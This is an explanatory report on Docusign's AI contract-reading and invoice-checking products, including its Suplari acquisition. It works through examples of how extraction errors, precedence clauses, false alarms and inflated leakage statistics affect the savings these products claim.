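Some fields also require interpretation. Workday's software looks for the date a contract takes effect and, if it finds none, uses the date of the last signature. Suppose the scanner contract took effect on January 1 but the last person signed on February 10. The three-year term ends on December 31, so the chain must give its 90 days' notice by October 2. A program that missed the January date and counted from the signature would set the deadline at November 11. If the chain gave notice that day, it would be 40 days late.

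Docusign lets customers measure accuracy on their own contracts. Jacobsen tells developers to set aside documents that the model hasn't trained on, write down the correct value of each field and run a test that compares those values with the extracted ones. The test produces an accuracy score for each field. If a score is too low, the developer changes the description or the examples and tries again before using the field on real work.

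This is more useful to a buyer than any vendor's average, but a small test proves little. If the software gets 19 of 20 contracts right, it scores 95%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. As with supplier matching, the score can also be misleadingly high when few contracts contain the term, because a program that always answers "none" will usually be right.

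The extracted values go into a record attached to the contract, so a user can trace a price to its source document. Other software can search the records by document type, status or party, retrieve extracted terms and clauses, and change a record. A purchasing system could fetch the current scanner price this way instead of relying on the $400 someone entered two years ago.

### One price in three documents

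A contract is often several documents, and the price in any one of them may be out of date. Suppose the grocery chain and Halden Devices have signed these:

- **The master agreement** sets a price of $400 per scanner, with 8% off after the first 1,000 in a calendar year. It also states that amendments override it, and that an order form overrides it only where the form names the section it changes.
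- **An amendment**, signed a year later, replaces the $400 with $380. It doesn't mention the discount.
- **An order form** for 300 scanners states that the discount in Section 4.2 doesn't apply to this order.

The chain has already bought 1,000 scanners that year when the 300 arrive. Halden bills them at $380 each, which is correct. A program that checks the invoice will reach a different conclusion depending on which documents it has read:

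| Documents read | Price per scanner | Total for 300 | Apparent overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master agreement only | $368.00 | $110,400 | $3,600 |
| Master agreement and amendment | $349.60 | $104,880 | $9,120 |
| All three | $380.00 | $114,000 | None |

The error is larger when the program reads the amendment without the order form than when it reads the master agreement alone. In both cases, the program extracts every number correctly but would still lead a buyer to demand money that Halden doesn't owe.

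The rule that sets which document overrides the other is called an order-of-precedence clause, and here it determines whether there was an overcharge. If the order form had said only "no discounts" without naming Section 4.2, the master agreement would have prevailed, the right price would have been $349.60, and the overcharge would have been real. A program therefore has to extract and apply the rule as well as extract the prices. Lawyers word these clauses in many ways, and some contracts have none.

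Before any of that, the program has to identify the three files as related. An amendment normally gives the name and date of the agreement it changes, so the program can look for that agreement among those with the same parties. Jacobsen's list of fields includes the date of the related master agreement, which would help with the search. Matching the files is harder when the amendment refers to a company by a former name, or when nobody uploaded the original agreement.

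Docusign presents its handling of amendments as a strength. In The AI Economy's *Docusign's Iris Is Done Assisting. Now It's Acting*, its chief technology officer, Sagnik Nandy, described a sales contract whose amendments each sit in a separate PDF. Software that doesn't understand agreements would count 10 files as 10 agreements and give wrong answers about the money involved. Docusign says its system recognizes the files as one contract's history, but Nandy gave no figure for how often it links them correctly. Even after grouping all three files in the scanner example, software would still get the price wrong if it applied the newest one without reading the precedence clause.

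### How errors add up

Calculating what the chain should have paid in October required five terms: the $400 price, the 8% discount, the threshold of 1,000 scanners, the calendar year for counting them, and the 1% weekly credit for lateness. If a program extracts each term correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one contract in four would have at least one wrong term. A sixth step with the same accuracy, such as finding the right amendment, would lower the chance of getting everything right to 74%.

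Real errors are rarely independent. A bad scan tends to cause errors in every term in a document, which concentrates the errors in fewer contracts. With five terms at 95% accuracy each, the share of contracts with no errors is between 75%, if no two errors fall in the same contract, and 95%, if errors always occur together. If errors were independent, the software would need about 99% accuracy on each term to get all five right in 95% of contracts.

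Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, said in the company's *Third Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that its average new IAM customer has more than 5,000 active contracts. If a company needed five terms from each of 5,000 contracts, then at 95% accuracy, with independent errors, the AI would get at least one term wrong in about 1,130 of them. Most of those mistakes would do no harm until someone relied on the term, but the company wouldn't know in advance which ones mattered.

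### What Docusign has disclosed about its models

On the same call, in December 2025, Thygesen estimated that training on customers' private contracts can raise precision and recall by 15 percentage points compared with Docusign's own models trained on public contracts.

The estimate leaves out the starting accuracy, which matters a lot because errors add up across terms. If accuracy per term rose from 80% to 95%, the share of contracts with five correct terms would rise from 33% to 77%. If it rose from 70% to 85%, the share would rise from 17% to 44%, which is still too low for checking invoices without a person. Thygesen also compared Docusign's models only with other Docusign models. A customer choosing between Iris and a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT would need to see them compared directly, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since then.

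Docusign has said less about the models. Thygesen described IAM as a combination of in-house AI and third-party technology but did not name the outside models in his prepared remarks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Iris can select the right model for a particular use. According to an undated NVIDIA customer story, Docusign runs its models on NVIDIA chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where one program serves models built in different software frameworks. Those models extract the parties' identities, the terms, and the start and end dates. These accounts suggest that "Iris" is a name for a collection of models, some of them probably small and specialized, and that Docusign can replace any of them without changing the name. An accuracy figure from 2025 may therefore describe software that customers no longer use.

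### Whose contracts train it

By the time of that call, Agreement Manager held about 150 million agreements from customers who had opted in, including 20 million added in October 2025. Docusign trains its AI only on data from customers who have consented, and only after anonymizing and aggregating that data.

Dmitri Krakovsky, Docusign's chief product officer, explains in *Docusign’s AI-Powered Future, With Customer Control at Its Core* that customers consent to AI training on their data in their contracts with Docusign, including when they buy an IAM plan on the website. The account then shows a data-sharing setting that is on by default, and an administrator can turn it off at any time. If the contract doesn't include consent, the setting stays off and the administrator can't change it. If an account has no such setting, Docusign doesn't train on its data, even if the contract would allow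 it.

Docusign accurately calls this a choice, but for a small company that buys a plan online, it works like an opt-out, because sharing continues until somebody finds the setting and turns it off. Krakovsky doesn't say what happens to models already trained on a company's contracts after the company turns the setting off.

The rule also covers only one side of a contract, since Docusign trains on documents that consenting accounts send or upload. If the grocery chain consents and Halden Devices doesn't, the scanner contract can still enter the training data through the chain's account, along with the prices Halden agreed to. Anonymizing the contract should keep Halden's name out, and a single price among millions of agreements reveals little. But a supplier that considers its terms confidential can't keep them out of training just by changing its own settings.

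### Tests of other systems

Researchers have tested how well AI models other than Iris read publicly available contracts. Many still use CUAD, a 2021 dataset of 510 commercial contracts in which legal annotators marked 41 kinds of information, such as renewal terms and caps on liability. When the best model at the time found 80% of the relevant passages, only 44% of the passages it picked out were right, though that result is now out of date.

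*ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 language models on contracts, four proprietary and 15 open. Each model had to find the clause that answered a question or reply that the contract had none. The proprietary models did better overall. The open models more often replied that there was no relevant clause when there was one. For a company looking for discounts, this is the costlier mistake, because the company is unlikely to recheck a contract that seems to contain none. Models gave less correct answers when they reasoned at length, perhaps because they overcomplicated simple questions.

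The testing company Vals AI compared legal AI products with lawyers in February 2025. The assistant from Harvey, a legal AI company, scored 94.8% on questions about documents. Lawyers did better than the products at redlining, or marking up a draft with proposed changes. Models have improved a lot since both tests, so the scores are probably a minimum for what good systems can do now.

Higher scores on these tests wouldn't show whether software can handle the scanner contract. CUAD's 41 categories include renewal terms and the notice needed to stop a renewal, but not unit prices or volume discounts. Each question also covers only one contract file, so a model can score well without having to decide whether an amendment or an order form prevails.

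### The assistant and the agents

Until 2026, customers mostly used the extracted terms through searches, lists and reports. On May 11, Docusign (2026) announced an assistant that answers questions about agreements in ordinary language, and AI agents that review contracts and move them forward. Ten days later, Docusign (2026) opened both to early users in the United States and planned to release them more widely there from July.

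The grocery chain could ask the assistant what it pays for scanners, and the assistant would answer with a citation to the contract. A buyer could then check the answer much faster, by opening the cited clause instead of searching 60 pages for it. But the citation doesn't show whether the clause is still in force. The assistant could correctly cite the $400 price in the master agreement and still be wrong, because the amendment had replaced it.

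The agents handle longer tasks. One kind checks a draft against the company's standards, suggests edits and asks the right people to approve them. Another monitors signed contracts in the background, tracks obligations and starts the next step when one is due. Customers can also build their own agents in a workspace called Agent Studio. For the scanner contract, an agent might detect in September that the notice period is about to run out, gather the chain's past correspondence with Halden and ask a manager whether to renew.

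The harm from an extraction error depends on how much the agent may do without approval. A manager who is reminded of a wrong deadline may notice the mistake, but if the agent sends Halden a notice ending the contract, it has already taken a legal step based on the error. Docusign says customers have final approval over what Iris produces, while its May announcement also describes agents that run on their own around the clock, with human oversight where needed. Both statements can be true if customers decide which steps require approval, but then the safeguard depends on how well each customer sets it up.

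### Opening the contracts to other companies' AI

Many companies already have an AI assistant from another vendor and don't want their staff to learn a second one. For them, Docusign offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and software. An AI system chooses one of the server's operations, such as searching a customer's agreements, and the server returns the result.

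Docusign had the server in beta by December 2025. On September 4, 2026, Docusign (2026) announced that it would open the server to every AI agent on September 30, and 24/7 Wall St. later reported that the server became generally available that day. The announcement named Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Slack and any other software that supports MCP, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Docusign Agreement Layer for the Agentic Enterprise Coming to Every Agent* (2026). The agent can be from any company, but each customer still has to connect it to the customer's own account.

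In Jacobsen's example, a user asks Claude which agreements lack an addendum on AI and data protection. Claude searches a field that Docusign's AI filled in earlier, finds the agreements marked "false" and lists them in plain language. Claude doesn't need to read the contracts for this, so its skill at reading them doesn't affect the result. If the earlier extraction overlooked an addendum, the list will wrongly include that agreement. Likewise, any agent that searches for contracts with a volume discount will miss the scanner contract if its discount field is empty.

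An agent can avoid this by retrieving and reading the clauses itself, which takes longer and costs more. That is probably worth it for a question about one supplier, but most companies will rely on the fields when a question covers 5,000 contracts.

### The December savings feature

On December 5, 2026, PYMNTS reported that Docusign's AI reads signed supplier agreements and flags discounts, credits and renewals that companies can miss. This resembles the product Docusign described when it bought Suplari a month earlier, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that it resulted from the deal.

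The feature probably doesn't use Suplari's technology, though this is unclear. PYMNTS describes it as reading contracts, which Iris already did. Pearson's example of finding unclaimed uptime credits needs only example contracts and a new field, and Docusign's product page for Iris advertises searching all of a customer's agreements for savings and renewal opportunities. When Bishop reported the acquisition on November 4, combining Suplari with Iris was still a plan. One month is very little time to connect two companies' products, although Docusign could have started before the announcement or used Suplari for a small part of the feature.

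The feature's limits will depend on whether it has access to payment data. Software can work out a renewal deadline from the contract alone, but for discounts and late-delivery credits it also needs order, delivery and billing records. Without them, it can list possible savings, but an employee has to check which ones the company missed.

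## Checking payments against contract terms

Docusign has announced that the combined product is meant to find savings and off-contract purchases, according to Bishop. How it will work is inferred here from what IAM and Suplari already do, and Docusign may build it differently.

Docusign advertised part of this idea before the deal. By June 2026, its product page *Intelligent Agreement Management (IAM) for Procurement* listed a feature that compares contracted prices to flag overcharges, short deliveries and missed credits. The stated purpose was to strengthen later renegotiations, which sounds more like a report for a buyer to read before the next round of talks than a check on every invoice. Suplari also offered to check invoices against negotiated rates, though it specialized in spending records and Docusign in contracts.

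### From an invoice line to the right price

To check one invoice line, a program has to:

1. identify the supplier;
2. find the contract that covers the purchase;
3. work out which terms applied on the day;
4. calculate what the company should have paid and compare it with what it did pay;
5. send any difference worth pursuing to a person.

Finding the contract is easy if the invoice or purchase order carries a contract number. Without one, the program has to narrow the candidates by supplier, item, date and the part of the company that placed the order. The grocery chain might have one contract with Halden Devices for buying scanners and another for repairing them, and an invoice line reading "SCNR SVC" would be easy to file under the wrong one. If no contract fits, the purchase may be off-contract or someone may have forgotten to upload the contract, and the payment looks the same either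 way.

Docusign's existing connector for the purchasing software Coupa could help match payments to newer contracts. When a procurement team submits a purchase request in Coupa, the connector generates a contract in Docusign CLM, another of Docusign's contract products. If the contract keeps the request's number, a program could use that number to find the matching order and invoice. A company would still need another way to match contracts it signed before installing the connector.

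The date that sets the price can also be unclear. Suppose Halden's price rises on April 1, and the chain orders scanners on March 20, receives them on April 5 and gets an invoice dated April 8. Some contracts fix the price when the buyer orders and others when the supplier delivers, so the program has to extract that rule too.

*Why 90% of Procurement Teams Struggle to Find Agreements Before a Renewal*, by Docusign product manager Katowitz, describes Iris reading a whole family of contracts together, so that a user can ask what notice period applies across all active amendments. Checking old invoices is harder because the program needs the terms as they stood on a past date. It has to keep every replaced price, with its start and end dates.

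To calculate overcharges correctly, the program must leave out tax and freight if the contract price excludes them, and check for later credits. If Halden bills $400 per scanner in October and credits $32 per scanner in January, the chain has paid the right price, but a program that reads only the October invoice will report an overcharge.

The company can't get money back for every kind of finding:

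| Finding | What the program compares | What the company can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | One invoice line and the price in force that day | A refund or credit from the supplier |
| Unclaimed volume discount | All purchases in the contract's year and the threshold | A refund or credit from the supplier |
| Unwanted renewal | The notice deadline, recent payments and other suppliers' prices | Lower spending later, if someone acts before the deadline |
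| Off-contract purchase | A payment and the contracts that cover the same item | Lower spending later |

### A volume discount under three names

Suppose the grocery chain buys insulated delivery crates from a firm called Norvane Packaging. The contract sets a price of $40 a crate, with 10% off above 50,000 crates a year. The chain buys 60,000 in a year and pays full price for all of them. Its ledger has the supplier under three names:

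| Supplier as written | Crates | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Norvane Packaging Ltd | 34,000 | $1,360,000 |
| NORVANE PKG | 16,000 | $640,000 |
| Norvane Packging Limited | 10,000 | $400,000 |
| **Total** | **60,000** | **$2,400,000** |

Without supplier matching, no discount appears to be due, because no single name's total exceeds 35,000. Linking two of the three names isn't enough either, because the largest two add up to exactly 50,000 and the discount starts above that. A program has to link all three names to find the discount.

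Even after it has linked all three, the amount Norvane owes depends on what the discount covers. If the discount applies only to crates above 50,000, Norvane owes $4 on each of 10,000 crates, or $40,000. If passing the threshold lowers the price of every crate, Norvane owes $4 on all 60,000, or $240,000. The phrase "10% off above 50,000 crates a year" could mean either, a difference of $200,000. Someone has to read the rest of the clause, and if that doesn't settle the meaning, the two companies have to negotiate.

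When a discount applies to every unit, a small counting error can also produce a large false claim. Suppose the chain had bought 48,000 crates, and the program added 5,000 from an unrelated firm with a similar name. It would count 53,000 and report that Norvane owed $212,000, when Norvane owed nothing. If the discount applied only to the extra crates, the same mistake would produce a false claim of $12,000.

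Even if the program had matched the names correctly, two details of the contract could rule out the discount. The contract's year might start in July, which could split the 60,000 crates between two contract years and leave both totals below the threshold. Or the names might belong to separate companies in one group, and the contract might count only purchases from the company that signed it. The buyer could still use the combined total in a negotiation, but not to claim the discount.

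### Renewals and off-contract purchases

Payments help a company decide whether to let a contract renew, because they show how much the company still buys under the contract and what it pays other suppliers for similar things. They are poor evidence of use when the price is a flat annual fee, since the company pays the same amount whether its staff use the product every day or never.

The warning also has to arrive early enough to act on. Katowitz cites Docusign research in which 90% of procurement teams said they struggle to find and properly evaluate supplier agreements within 30 days of a renewal deadline, and recommends creating a renewal task 90 days before a contract expires. The scanner contract requires 90 days' notice, so that task would appear on October 2, the last day the chain could give notice. The software should count back from the notice deadline. Once that deadline has passed,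 there is normally nothing to claim, because the supplier has done nothing wrong.

To find off-contract purchases, the program takes a payment that matches no contract and uses its category to search for a contract that covers the same item. It would link the 20 scanners a store manager bought online to the Halden contract. The online shop owes the chain nothing because it charged its advertised price. The chain gains only if it uses the finding to prevent similar purchases, but a manager whose scanners are two weeks late may have good reason to buy elsewhere.

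Buying from another supplier can cost more than the difference in price. If the chain bought 49,000 crates from Norvane and 2,000 from someone else, buying those 2,000 elsewhere kept it below the discount threshold. If it had bought all 51,000 from Norvane, a discount on every crate would have been worth $204,000. A program that only compares prices line by line would miss the lost discount, even if it flagged all 2,000 crates.

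### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 invoice lines are wrong, and a checking system catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the 99,000 correct lines. It would flag 900 real errors and 1,980 correct lines, so about 31% of its flags would be right.

If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flag, reviewing all the flags takes 720 hours, including 495 spent on correct invoices. At $50 an hour, the review costs $36,000, or $40 for each real error found. The check pays for itself only if correcting an error recovers more than $40 on average, before counting the price of the software. Errors on invoices for crates and scanners can easily exceed that amount, but errors on invoices for label rolls are unlikely to.

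In this example, reducing false alarms helps the reviewers more than catching more errors. If the system caught every wrong line but still flagged 2% of the correct ones, about 34% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90% of the wrong lines but flagged only 1% of the correct ones, 48% of its flags would be right.

Many flags have the same cause, so reviewing them may take less work than checking each one separately. If the program has an outdated price for scanners, it may flag every scanner invoice that year, and a reviewer who checks the clause once can dismiss them all. Real errors can also share a cause, such as a wrong price in the purchasing software's item list. It therefore makes sense to group flags by contract and cause, with the largest amounts first. A company that ignores small differences should apply its cutoff to each group's total, or it will miss a $5 overcharge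 that occurs 8,000 times.

### Wrong claims and confidential prices

If the company turned all 2,880 flags into claims without review, it would wrongly accuse its suppliers of overcharging 1,980 times, and it would have to answer to them for those claims even though software produced them. The risk is greater if the company deducts the money from its next payment instead of asking for a refund. If the claim is wrong, the company has underpaid a valid invoice and, depending on the contract, may owe interest or be in breach. It could recover those costs from the software vendor only if the vendor's terms allowed it.

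A person should therefore approve a claim before the company sends it. Along with the flag, that person needs to see the invoice, the clause with any amendments, the calculation and any credits the supplier has already given. Katowitz takes a similar view of the AI in IAM, writing that procurement staff's judgment "is the whole point".

Reviewers can also mistakenly dismiss a valid claim. PwC's *The cost of poor contract management* points out that companies typically require senior approval to spend a large sum but rarely to forgo an unpaid rebate, although both affect total cost in the same way. If a junior buyer can close the Norvane flag with one click, the chain may give up $240,000 without any manager knowing. A sensible rule would require the same approval to dismiss a claim as to spend the same amount.

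The review also spreads confidential information. An alert that Halden charged $400 instead of $368 reveals the negotiated price to anyone who can open it. In many companies, accounts payable clerks see invoices but not contracts, so the company has to either give them the relevant clause or send the alert to someone in procurement who already has access. The company should also apply the same restriction to every report and chatbot answer that uses the price, which is harder than locking the original file.

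Contracts often also limit whom the buyer may tell about the terms. A company that uses Suplari but keeps its contracts in another vendor's software would have to share its suppliers' prices with one more company to get the full check. It should first find out whether its contracts allow that. It would be a more serious problem if Docusign pooled customers' records to tell the grocery chain what its competitors pay Halden. The announced plan doesn't require this, since a company can check its invoices using only its own contracts and payments.

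### Where the 9% figure comes from

Sellers of contract software often cite an estimate that companies lose about 9% of a contract's value. The estimate comes from World Commerce & Contracting (WorldCC), a nonprofit association for people who work on contracts. In 2014 the association, then called IACCM, put the average loss at 9.2%. WorldCC's *The ROI of contracting excellence* (2023), a joint project with the consulting firm Deloitte, lowered the estimate to 8.6%. The best performers lost a little over 3%, and the worst lost more than 20%.

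The later figure is an estimate based on what people in the field reported in workshops, interviews, roundtables and online surveys between April 2021 and December 2022. The data covered 1,236 organizations, and WorldCC did not audit payments to reach the estimate. Deloitte sells contract management services, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

The loss also includes much more than overpaid invoices. It covers sellers as well as buyers, and WorldCC accepts that some of it is unavoidable, because disruptions, early terminations and changes in requirements will always affect contracts. Legal Dive's report on the study says it also includes the cost of penalties. The average combines industries with very different losses. WorldCC puts the loss and the cost of handling contracts together at 2–4% of revenue for an average consumer goods company, but at more than 15% in industries with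 large capital projects. A grocery chain that buys mostly standard goods is probably closer to the consumer goods company.

The original research is hard to check. WorldCC's *Weaknesses in Contract Management Exposed* (2013), which may be an early stage of the same work, says the association had established the return on better contract management, but only paying members can open the full resource.

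The figure has been widely repeated. KPMG's *Pandemic highlights broken contract processes* (2021) gave it as "more than 9%". By August 2025, the base had changed to revenue. *The multi million dollar leak in your contracts and how to stop it* (2025) attributes to WorldCC the finding that the average business loses almost 9% of its annual revenue. For a company with $1 billion in revenue and $600 million in supplier contracts, this change raises the estimated loss from $54 million to $90 million. In SupplyChainBrain's *Poor Contract Management Creates 'Ticking Risks' for Procurement Departments*, the software vendor Vallor credits a similar figure, up to 9% of revenue, to McKinsey. The similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, a common origin.

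### Newer estimates of 5.4% and 11%

WorldCC has since published two other averages. *Stop the leakage* (September 2025) gives a loss of 5.4% of contract value, and WorldCC's partner in that research appears to be Icertis, which sells contract software. *Closing the procurement value gap*, produced with Ironclad, another contract software company, gives 11% for procurement contracts. The studies had different partners and probably counted different things, so the differences between 8.6%, 5.4% and 11% are not evidence of a trend.

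The 11% figure is more useful than the others because it comes with a breakdown. Ironclad's *The Organizational Design Problem Costing Your Business Millions* gives these parts, as shares of contract value:

- unused clauses, such as volume discounts: 1–2%
- overpayment from price adjustments that nobody tracked: 1–2%
- charges for work beyond the agreed scope: 2–3%
- penalties and disputes: 1–2%
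- poor negotiation: 2–3%

Procurement and Supply's *Procurement contracts leaking 11 percent of value due to enterprise-wide failures* attributes another 2–3% to renewal costs from poor planning. It describes the whole 11% as value lost after signing, but part of that loss comes from poor negotiation, which happens before signing and can't be undone by comparing invoices with the contract.

A check of prices and discounts is designed to catch the first two items. They come to 2–4% of contract value, roughly a fifth to a third of the headline number, but recovering all of it would require the software to find every case and suppliers to pay every claim. Renewal alerts could add to the savings, and a careful check might also catch some of the charges for extra work.

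Ironclad's account of the 11% doesn't give the sample or explain how the parts of that figure were measured. WorldCC's *Contracting the overlooked source of procurement value* says the loss includes opportunities that never materialized and is invisible to most organizations. If so, their staff probably couldn't estimate it accurately in a survey.

The consulting firm Bain has a much lower estimate for sellers. Bain's *It's in the Contract, or Is It?* says that better contract management can restore revenue equal to about 1% of a company's sales. Some of that money would come from customers. If Halden forgot to charge the grocery chain an agreed price increase, a thorough check by the chain would reveal the underpayment, and the chain would have to decide whether to tell Halden. A fair measure of the value of checking would subtract such underpayments from the overcharges.

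### Docusign's own figures

The largest figure Docusign cites comes from a survey it ran with Deloitte. Deloitte's *Unlocking the value of agreement management* estimates that poor handling of agreements costs the world economy $1.8 trillion a year, which the summary rounds to nearly $2 trillion. About $1 trillion of that is lost productivity and higher operating costs, and about $800 billion is lost revenue, for example from delayed sales. Very little of this resembles the chain's overpayment for scanners. The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders in 10 countries and interviewed another 17. Only 8% of those surveyed worked in procurement, and the survey didn't measure overpayments to suppliers directly.

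Docusign also advertises on its procurement product page that 23% of savings from vendors go unclaimed. The footnote cites only "Docusign Internal Research, 2024" and gives no sample or method. Even if the figure is right, it is a share of savings, which are a small share of spending. If the grocery chain had negotiated 5% off $100 million of purchases and failed to claim 23% of the discount, it would have lost $1.15 million, a little over 1% of what it spent.

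Katowitz says a Deloitte and Docusign study found that companies using centralized, AI-powered agreement management cut their overall vendor spend by 33%. This is very hard to believe, because it is three times the highest of WorldCC's averages, which already include losses that no software could prevent. A company spending $100 million would have to get the same goods and services for $67 million, or stop buying a third of them. The original figure may have referred to something narrower than overall vendor spend.

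### From savings found to money received

The chain could recover much less from the Norvane claim than the software reports. Suppose the software applies the discount to every crate and reports a saving of $240,000. Norvane replies that the discount covers only the crates above 50,000 and offers a $40,000 credit against next year's orders. The chain accepts because it needs the crates. A dashboard could still list $240,000 in savings identified, although the chain has received no cash and will get the $40,000 only if it keeps buying from Norvane. The net saving would be that $40,000 minus the cost of the review and the software.

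According to PwC, some contract managers hesitate to use their rights against suppliers for fear of harming the relationship. Suppliers use their own rights without the same worry, for instance by applying for more money when the scope of the work changes. Software can give a hesitant manager a well-documented claim, but the manager may still not pursue it.

Vendors' lists of savings also tend to mix money that suppliers already owe with savings that would have to be negotiated. Docusign's *Find savings in vendor agreements with AI-powered analysis* includes unclaimed rebates and service credits alongside contracts that might be worth renegotiating. Suppliers have already agreed to the rebates they owe, but they can refuse to lower their prices. BT's £8.7 million in savings "identified" with Suplari could contain any proportion of the two.

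The WorldCC and Deloitte surveys estimate losses, so they can't establish how much money a checking system recovers. Recovery audits come closer to measuring this. Specialists review a company's past payments and claim refunds from its suppliers, often for a share of the proceeds, so both the specialists and the company have a reason to count the money actually refunded. But the company's own staff might have caught some of the same errors, and an audit alone can't show which ones only the software would have found.

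To test whether the new system recovers more money, the grocery chain could assign half its suppliers to it at random and leave the rest to its usual process. After a year, it could compare the refunds and credits received from each half, minus the cost of review. It would have to divide suppliers rather than invoices, because a volume discount depends on the whole year's purchases from a supplier. An auditor could also check a random sample of the lines the system didn't flag to estimate how many errors it missed.

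Few companies will want to go to that much trouble before buying software. Ironclad's *Closing the Procurement Value Gap with Deloitte* recommends measuring the loss in a single high-value category first, which is a reasonable trial. But a company will probably pick the category where it expects the most errors. If it then applies that category's loss rate to its total spending, it will greatly overestimate how much money it can recover.

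## Why Docusign is moving into procurement

Most of Docusign's subscriptions are still for products other than IAM, mainly electronic signatures. The company wants existing customers to upgrade to IAM and use it in more departments. Procurement is a natural target because its managers can weigh the cost of the software against the money they recover from suppliers.

On an earnings call in June 2026, Docusign's chief executive, Allan Thygesen, said the company wanted one platform for everyone in a business who handles contracts, with versions suited to each department. According to MarketBeat's *Docusign Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, IAM sales were growing fastest among large North American companies, even though Docusign was only beginning to offer it to them. Suplari also sells to large companies.

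### IAM's share of Docusign's subscriptions

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions, which Docusign measures on a single date. If the grocery chain started a $120,000 one-year IAM subscription on October 31, the last day of the quarter, Docusign's ARR would rise by $120,000 that day, but almost none of the money would count as revenue for that quarter under accounting rules.

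| Quarter ended | IAM's share of ARR | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2026 | 12.6% | $830 million | 9% |
| July 31, 2026 | 15.1% | $876 million | 9% |
| October 31, 2026 | 17.4% | $896.9 million | 9.6% |

IAM's share was 10.8% at the end of January. In June, Docusign expected it to reach about 18% by the end of its financial year on January 31, 2027. It raised that forecast to 18–19% in September and, as 24/7 Wall St. reported, to 19–20% in December. Total revenue has grown much more steadily. Exchange rates added about one percentage point to growth in the October quarter, EconoTimes reported. Without that, revenue would have risen by about 8.6%.

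These results don't include Suplari, which could affect the year-end figures, but probably not by much. Docusign's September forecasts implied revenue of about $909 million for the quarter ending in January, and its December forecast is $910–912 million. Docusign also raised its forecast for ARR growth from 8.5–9% to 9–9.25%, which adds about $12 million in ARR at the midpoint. Suplari's subscriptions could be part of that increase if Docusign counts them in ARR.

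### New spending or a change of plan

When a customer replaces a signature subscription with an IAM plan, money that Docusign was already receiving can move into the IAM category. IAM's share can therefore rise without an equal increase in what customers spend with Docusign.

The company's forecasts suggest that a lot of this is happening. For every $100 of ARR that Docusign had in January 2026, they imply these amounts a year later:

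| | January 2026 | January 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IAM | $10.80 | $20.71–$21.85 |
| Everything else | $89.20 | $87.20–$88.49 |
| Total | $100.00 | $109.00–$109.25 |

IAM would grow by about $10 to $11, more than the company as a whole, while everything else would shrink slightly. The decline is more likely to come from customers moving to IAM than from cancellations, because the number of customers is rising and Docusign says it is keeping more of its existing business.

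Management says a customer's first upgrade to IAM increases its spending by more than 30% on average, according to 金融界's *DocuSign第三财季营收8.97亿美元超预期 上调全年指引* (2026), a Chinese report on the December earnings call. Suppose a customer paying $100 for signatures switches to a $130 IAM plan. If Docusign counts the whole plan as IAM, IAM's ARR rises by $130 but the company's total rises by only $30, so about 23% of the apparent IAM growth is new spending.

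If all of IAM's growth this year came from upgrades like that one, it would add about $2.30 to $2.55 of new spending for each $100 of starting ARR, or roughly a quarter of the company's forecast growth. The true amount is probably higher, because Docusign also expects growth from new IAM customers and from existing ones that expand their plans. It hasn't said how much comes from each group.

Docusign's dollar net retention is consistent with this estimate. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, after subtracting cancellations. It was about 103% in the July quarter for customers who buy directly from Docusign, according to AlphaSense's *DocuSign Inc Earnings*. Those customers were therefore spending about 3% more in total, and IAM upgrades could account for most of that increase. New customers would then be the larger source of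 growth. Docusign is adding them mainly through online sales, which tend to bring in small accounts.

The average upgrade figure also comes from customers who chose to upgrade, and they probably had more use for IAM than those who haven't. In the spring, 40,000 companies had IAM, about 2% of Docusign's nearly 1.9 million customers. Since they accounted for 12.6% of ARR, they paid about six times as much as the average customer. As Docusign tries to upgrade the rest, it may find fewer customers willing to pay 30% more.

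Products such as Suplari could help Docusign sell its IAM plans. A plan that only stores and searches contracts may be hard to sell to a company that is satisfied with signatures. If the plan also finds overpayments, the company's finance department can measure the benefit.

Even so, Suplari would have to sell very well to change Docusign's overall growth. One percent of Docusign's expected ARR is about $35 million. If large companies paid $200,000 a year each for spend analysis, Docusign would need 175 of them to reach that amount. Nearly 1,300 customers each spend more than $300,000 a year with Docusign, so more than one in eight of them would have to buy it. Spend analysis could also help indirectly by persuading customers to move to IAM or to stay with Docusign, but outsiders would find that hard to see in the results.

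### Seal, Clause and Lexion

Docusign has bought AI companies to improve its contract software before. In 2020, it announced that it would buy Seal Software, which made AI for analyzing contracts, for $188 million. Docusign had invested in Seal in March 2019 and was reselling Seal's main application to its own customers, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Seal. After the purchase, Docusign sold contract analysis under its own product names, including Insight.

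In 2021, Docusign bought Clause, a startup that worked on contracts whose terms could trigger actions in other software, such as a payment after a delivery. The AI agents that Docusign introduced in 2026 are meant to do something similar, though they may not use any of Clause's technology.

Docusign then bought Lexion in 2024 for $165 million in cash. Lexion's founders had met at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and started the company in 2018. Lexion first helped legal departments manage contracts, then expanded to sales, IT, finance and personnel departments. GeekWire reported that it tripled its revenue in 2022 and raised about $36 million in total. Docusign planned to build Lexion's AI into IAM, which it had introduced a month before announcing the deal.

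Docusign also kept Lexion's leaders, at least at first, which suggests that it wanted the people as much as the product. When the deal closed, Lexion's chief executive became a vice president of product management and its chief technology officer became a vice president of engineering, according to GeekWire. The third founder joined as a principal engineer.

Docusign bought two companies with similar contract-reading AI, Seal and Lexion, in about four years, possibly because large language models had overtaken Seal's older methods. Buying a product in this field may give a company a lead for only a few years.

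Docusign's 2026 results don't show whether buying Seal, Clause or Lexion paid off, because they include only a combined share of annual recurring revenue for the whole Intelligent Agreement Management (IAM) platform. IAM's faster growth since the Lexion acquisition is weak evidence of success, because Docusign also added many features of its own and had a sales force promoting the platform.

Suplari differs from all three because it mainly analyzes payment records. Docusign therefore has to connect payment data with contract data, rather than just use Suplari to improve its existing contract reader. It also has to sell the result to people who may never have used Docusign for anything but signatures.

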